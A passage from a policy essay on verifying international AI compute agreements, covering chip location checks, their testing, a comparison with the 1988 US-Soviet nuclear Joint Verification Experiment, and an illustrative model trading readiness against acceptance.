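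The main technical worry about ping-based location verification is jitter, the variation in how long an honest chip takes to reply. *5G CATS* explains that jitter forces the server's operator to accept slower replies, which gives a smuggler time to relay an answer over fast fibre from a restricted country. A mandate would show how much jitter there is under real network conditions in Malaysian or Indonesian data centres.

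*5G CATS* proposes putting a 5G radio inside the chip's package, so that the timing no longer depends on the owner's software or servers. In simulations of an otherwise idle mobile network, nearly all the round-trip times fell within a range of 2.6 ms. The design also gives each chip short-lived "execution leases", so a chip would stop working if nobody renewed its lease. Smugglers would find this design harder to defeat than a software ping, but it is close to the kill switch that Beijing accused Washington of wanting. If simple pings proved too weak under a mandate, American officials might turn to designs that China would find much harder to accept.

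A mandate might also produce little evidence about pings, because Huizenga's amendment would let exporters rely on audits or company statements instead. The Fund mentions that data centres with no outside network connection could use these alternatives, which is sensible for export control. But militaries and intelligence agencies often keep sensitive computers on isolated networks, where an agreement would probably be hardest to verify.

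### What enforcement would leave unproven

The Fund itself says that the Act verifies "where chips are, not what they compute". A chip in Johor would pass the location check even if it was training a model that an agreement banned.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That result came from cloud computing where nobody was trying to hide training. Researchers have not systematically tested the software against owners who disguise training as other work, and a location mandate would not require such tests.

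Smugglers are also weaker opponents than governments. A smuggler gives up when evasion costs too much to be profitable, while a government may spend far more than the chips are worth and can order its chipmakers to help. If smugglers defeated a check, that would be strong evidence that it couldn't support an agreement, but a check that stopped smugglers might still fail against a government.

Enforcement is also a poor way to measure how much a check misses. Suppose American officials find 2,000 diverted chips in a year. They can't tell whether smugglers diverted 2,500 or 20,000 in total, because they have no count of the chips they missed. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Years of routine inspections had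 not exposed this weakness. To measure what a check misses, testers have to set up some of the cheating themselves.

### Testing without a mandate

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested location verification on a small scale, using rented Nvidia chips and 167 landmark servers. The method placed an older V100 chip within 270 km of its declared site and rejected all 11 decoys. It located a newer B200 to within 44 km. Eleven decoys are too few to prove much, since a method that missed one decoy in five would still reject all eleven about 9 per cent of the time. Testing more decoys would cost little and would not require new US legislation.

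The experiment also identified each chip by physical differences in its internal response times, without using Nvidia's secret keys. This method gives a weaker guarantee than a key and is meant for data centres that cooperate. But with more work, it could remove one Chinese objection, that an American company controls the keys.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest another test that needs no signal from the chip. An inspector picks chips at random by serial number, and their owners have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. An agreement could use a neutral office instead. The method would also work for Huawei's chips, but it wouldn't reveal anything about what the chips compute.

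Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool could provide practical experience on a larger scale, which CSET's simulations can't, though mostly to Nvidia and American officials.

| Way of testing | Likely scale | Who tries to cheat | Can it test what chips compute? | Who can examine the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tracking mandate | Large | Smugglers | No | American officials and exporters |
| Nvidia's own tool | Large | Some smugglers | Not in its present use | Nvidia and American officials |
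| Laboratory trials | Small | Experts hired to attack the system | Yes | Anyone, if the laboratory publishes them |
| Joint US–Chinese trials | Small at first | Experts from both countries | Yes | Both governments |

Laboratory and joint trials can't reproduce everything that goes wrong with hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can address the harder problem of checking computation without treating China as the target. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that developing verification jointly could make each country trust the result more, and so make both more likely to use it. Dong Ting calls for joint design for similar reasons.

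The same paper warns that joint work could expose sensitive information, such as how a data centre is secured. Running the first trials in a purpose-built facility that holds no valuable models would avoid much of this risk.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. On 3 July 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests above 150 kilotons. Both governments said they were observing the limit, but the treaty was not ratified for 16 years, partly because American officials and senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

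The existing method estimated an explosion's power from seismic waves recorded outside the Soviet Union. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the US government rated its accuracy at a factor of two, so that 95 per cent of readings for a 150-kiloton explosion would be between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushed the cable from the end. They estimated the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened.

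By August 1986 the United States had tried this arrangement four times at its own site in Nevada. It predicted that readings at Soviet sites would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In September 1987 the two governments agreed in principle to hold an experiment but still disagreed about the method, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. That December they agreed that each would measure explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, and they signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May 1988. Each team would bring its own equipment to both explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*.

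The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August. In a statement that day, published by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House said it hoped to give the Soviet Union "the information it needs to accept" routine American use of CORRTEX. Van der Vink and Paine report that CORRTEX, the method Washington favoured, put the explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. The Soviet seismic method, which Washington distrusted, gave 140, within the limit. The readings are compatible, because with an error factor of 1.3 a reading of 163 kilotons could come from an explosion of only 125.

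The second explosion followed on 14 September at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan. Another White House statement from the Reagan Library (1988) said the experiments had shown that CORRTEX was effective. The two governments completed a verification protocol on 1 June 1990, according to the United Nations' *Treaty on the limitation of underground nuclear weapon tests* (1974). The US Senate consented to ratification on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December.

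For tests above 50 kilotons, the protocol let each country use CORRTEX-type measurements, seismic measurements or both, according to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974).

### What the experiment means for AI verification

Four American trials in Nevada did not end the dispute, and the two governments reached a protocol only after measuring explosions together at both sites. That supports joint testing over testing by one country. A US mandate would resemble the Nevada trials, except that its checks would be meant to catch Chinese smuggling.

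There was also a technical reason to test at both sites. American scientists applied a formula based on Nevada data to an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965 and got an estimate of 300 kilotons, because seismic waves travel differently through the rock there. Experience with Nvidia chips in Malaysia could likewise be a poor guide to Huawei chips in China, because the hardware and networks are different.

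The treaty is mixed evidence for the first step of the precondition argument. The two countries signed it and observed it for years without an agreed method of precise measurement, but they didn't ratify it until they had one. The stakes were also fairly low. Van der Vink and Paine think the United States probably chose the limit of 150 kilotons because it would interfere little with the American weapons programme. States may accept a modest AI agreement before verification is mature, but they may demand better checks for one that restricts them more.

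The experiment is evidence against the second step. It consisted of two explosions, and neither government was trying to deceive the other's scientists, yet the treaty still entered into force. Its protocol provided for further practice. If a country carried out fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other could take CORRTEX-type measurements of two of its smaller tests. The stated purpose was to build confidence and improve each country's own monitoring. An AI agreement could also begin with limited checks and a programme for improving them.

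AI verification would start from a worse position, however. A large nuclear explosion sends seismic waves around the world, so each country could roughly check on the other's tests without its cooperation. Training an AI model produces no comparable signal.

How much the experiment contributed to ratification is uncertain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the experiment's success led to ratification. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to further limits was political, because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to continue nuclear testing and used doubts about verification to delay a complete ban. Their account is not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group with its own seismic project in the Soviet Union. But they quote a former Pentagon official who wrote in 1988 that some of his colleagues valued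 CORRTEX's limitations because time spent on it helped them resist a complete ban.

The administration complained that seismologists lacked data from inside the Soviet Union, yet it rejected a congressional proposal to put 12 seismic stations there. A government that doesn't want an agreement can always ask for more proof that verification works, and either Washington or Beijing could do this with an AI agreement.

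Two other Cold War episodes are relevant to organising a joint trial. In 1979 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a seismic station at Obninsk, but Washington then withheld the equipment because of technology controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. A verification trial in China using advanced Nvidia chips could face the same problem, because it would need an American export licence. In May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary stations around the Soviet test site, two years before the official experiment. Universities could perhaps begin a US–Chinese trial in the same way.

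### Weighing readiness against acceptance

A mandate could make a mechanism more likely to work and China less likely to accept it. If readiness and acceptance are independent, the trade-off is simple:

chance of a usable regime = chance that the mechanism is ready × chance that both governments accept it

The values below are invented to show how the trade-off works.

| Case | Readiness | Acceptance | Chance of a usable regime |
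|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Mandate, with a small loss of acceptance | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Mandate, with a larger loss of acceptance | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The mandate helps only if it raises readiness by a larger factor than it lowers acceptance. Here it raises readiness by a factor of about 1.67, so it helps as long as acceptance stays above 0.24.

An increase in readiness from 0.3 to 0.5 is a generous estimate of the mandate's effect. Suppose an agreement needs both location checks, with a 0.6 chance of being ready, and checks on computation, with a 0.5 chance. Multiplying these gives the original readiness of 0.3. Even if the mandate made location checks certain to be ready, overall readiness would rise only to 0.5, because the mandate does not improve checks on computation. If it raised the chance for location checks to 0.75, overall readiness would be 0.375.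 With acceptance at 0.3, the chance of a usable regime would then be about 0.11, slightly lower than without a mandate.

The mandate also has to do better than other kinds of testing. If laboratory and joint trials raised readiness to 0.4 and left acceptance at 0.4, the product would be 0.16, which is higher than in either case with a mandate.

Readiness probably affects acceptance. A government might refuse an untried design but accept a device that its own engineers had tested. If the probability of acceptance rose to 0.6 once a mechanism was ready, the chance of a mechanism being both ready and accepted without a mandate would be 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. Readiness could also reduce acceptance, since Beijing might be more determined to keep out of Chinese data centres a location check that had caught many smugglers.

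Acceptance also affects readiness, because engineers can't properly test a mechanism on Huawei's chips in Chinese data centres without China's cooperation. Outside events could advance or set back both. A serious AI accident might bring more money for verification research and make both governments more willing to use the results, while a crisis over Taiwan could stop joint research and end negotiations.

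The formula also requires Washington's acceptance. A successful mandate might give American officials more confidence in hardware verification, which would offset some of the loss of acceptance in Beijing. That confidence would help little if American leaders didn't want the limits that verification was meant to support, as van der Vink and Paine believe was true of nuclear testing in the 1980s.
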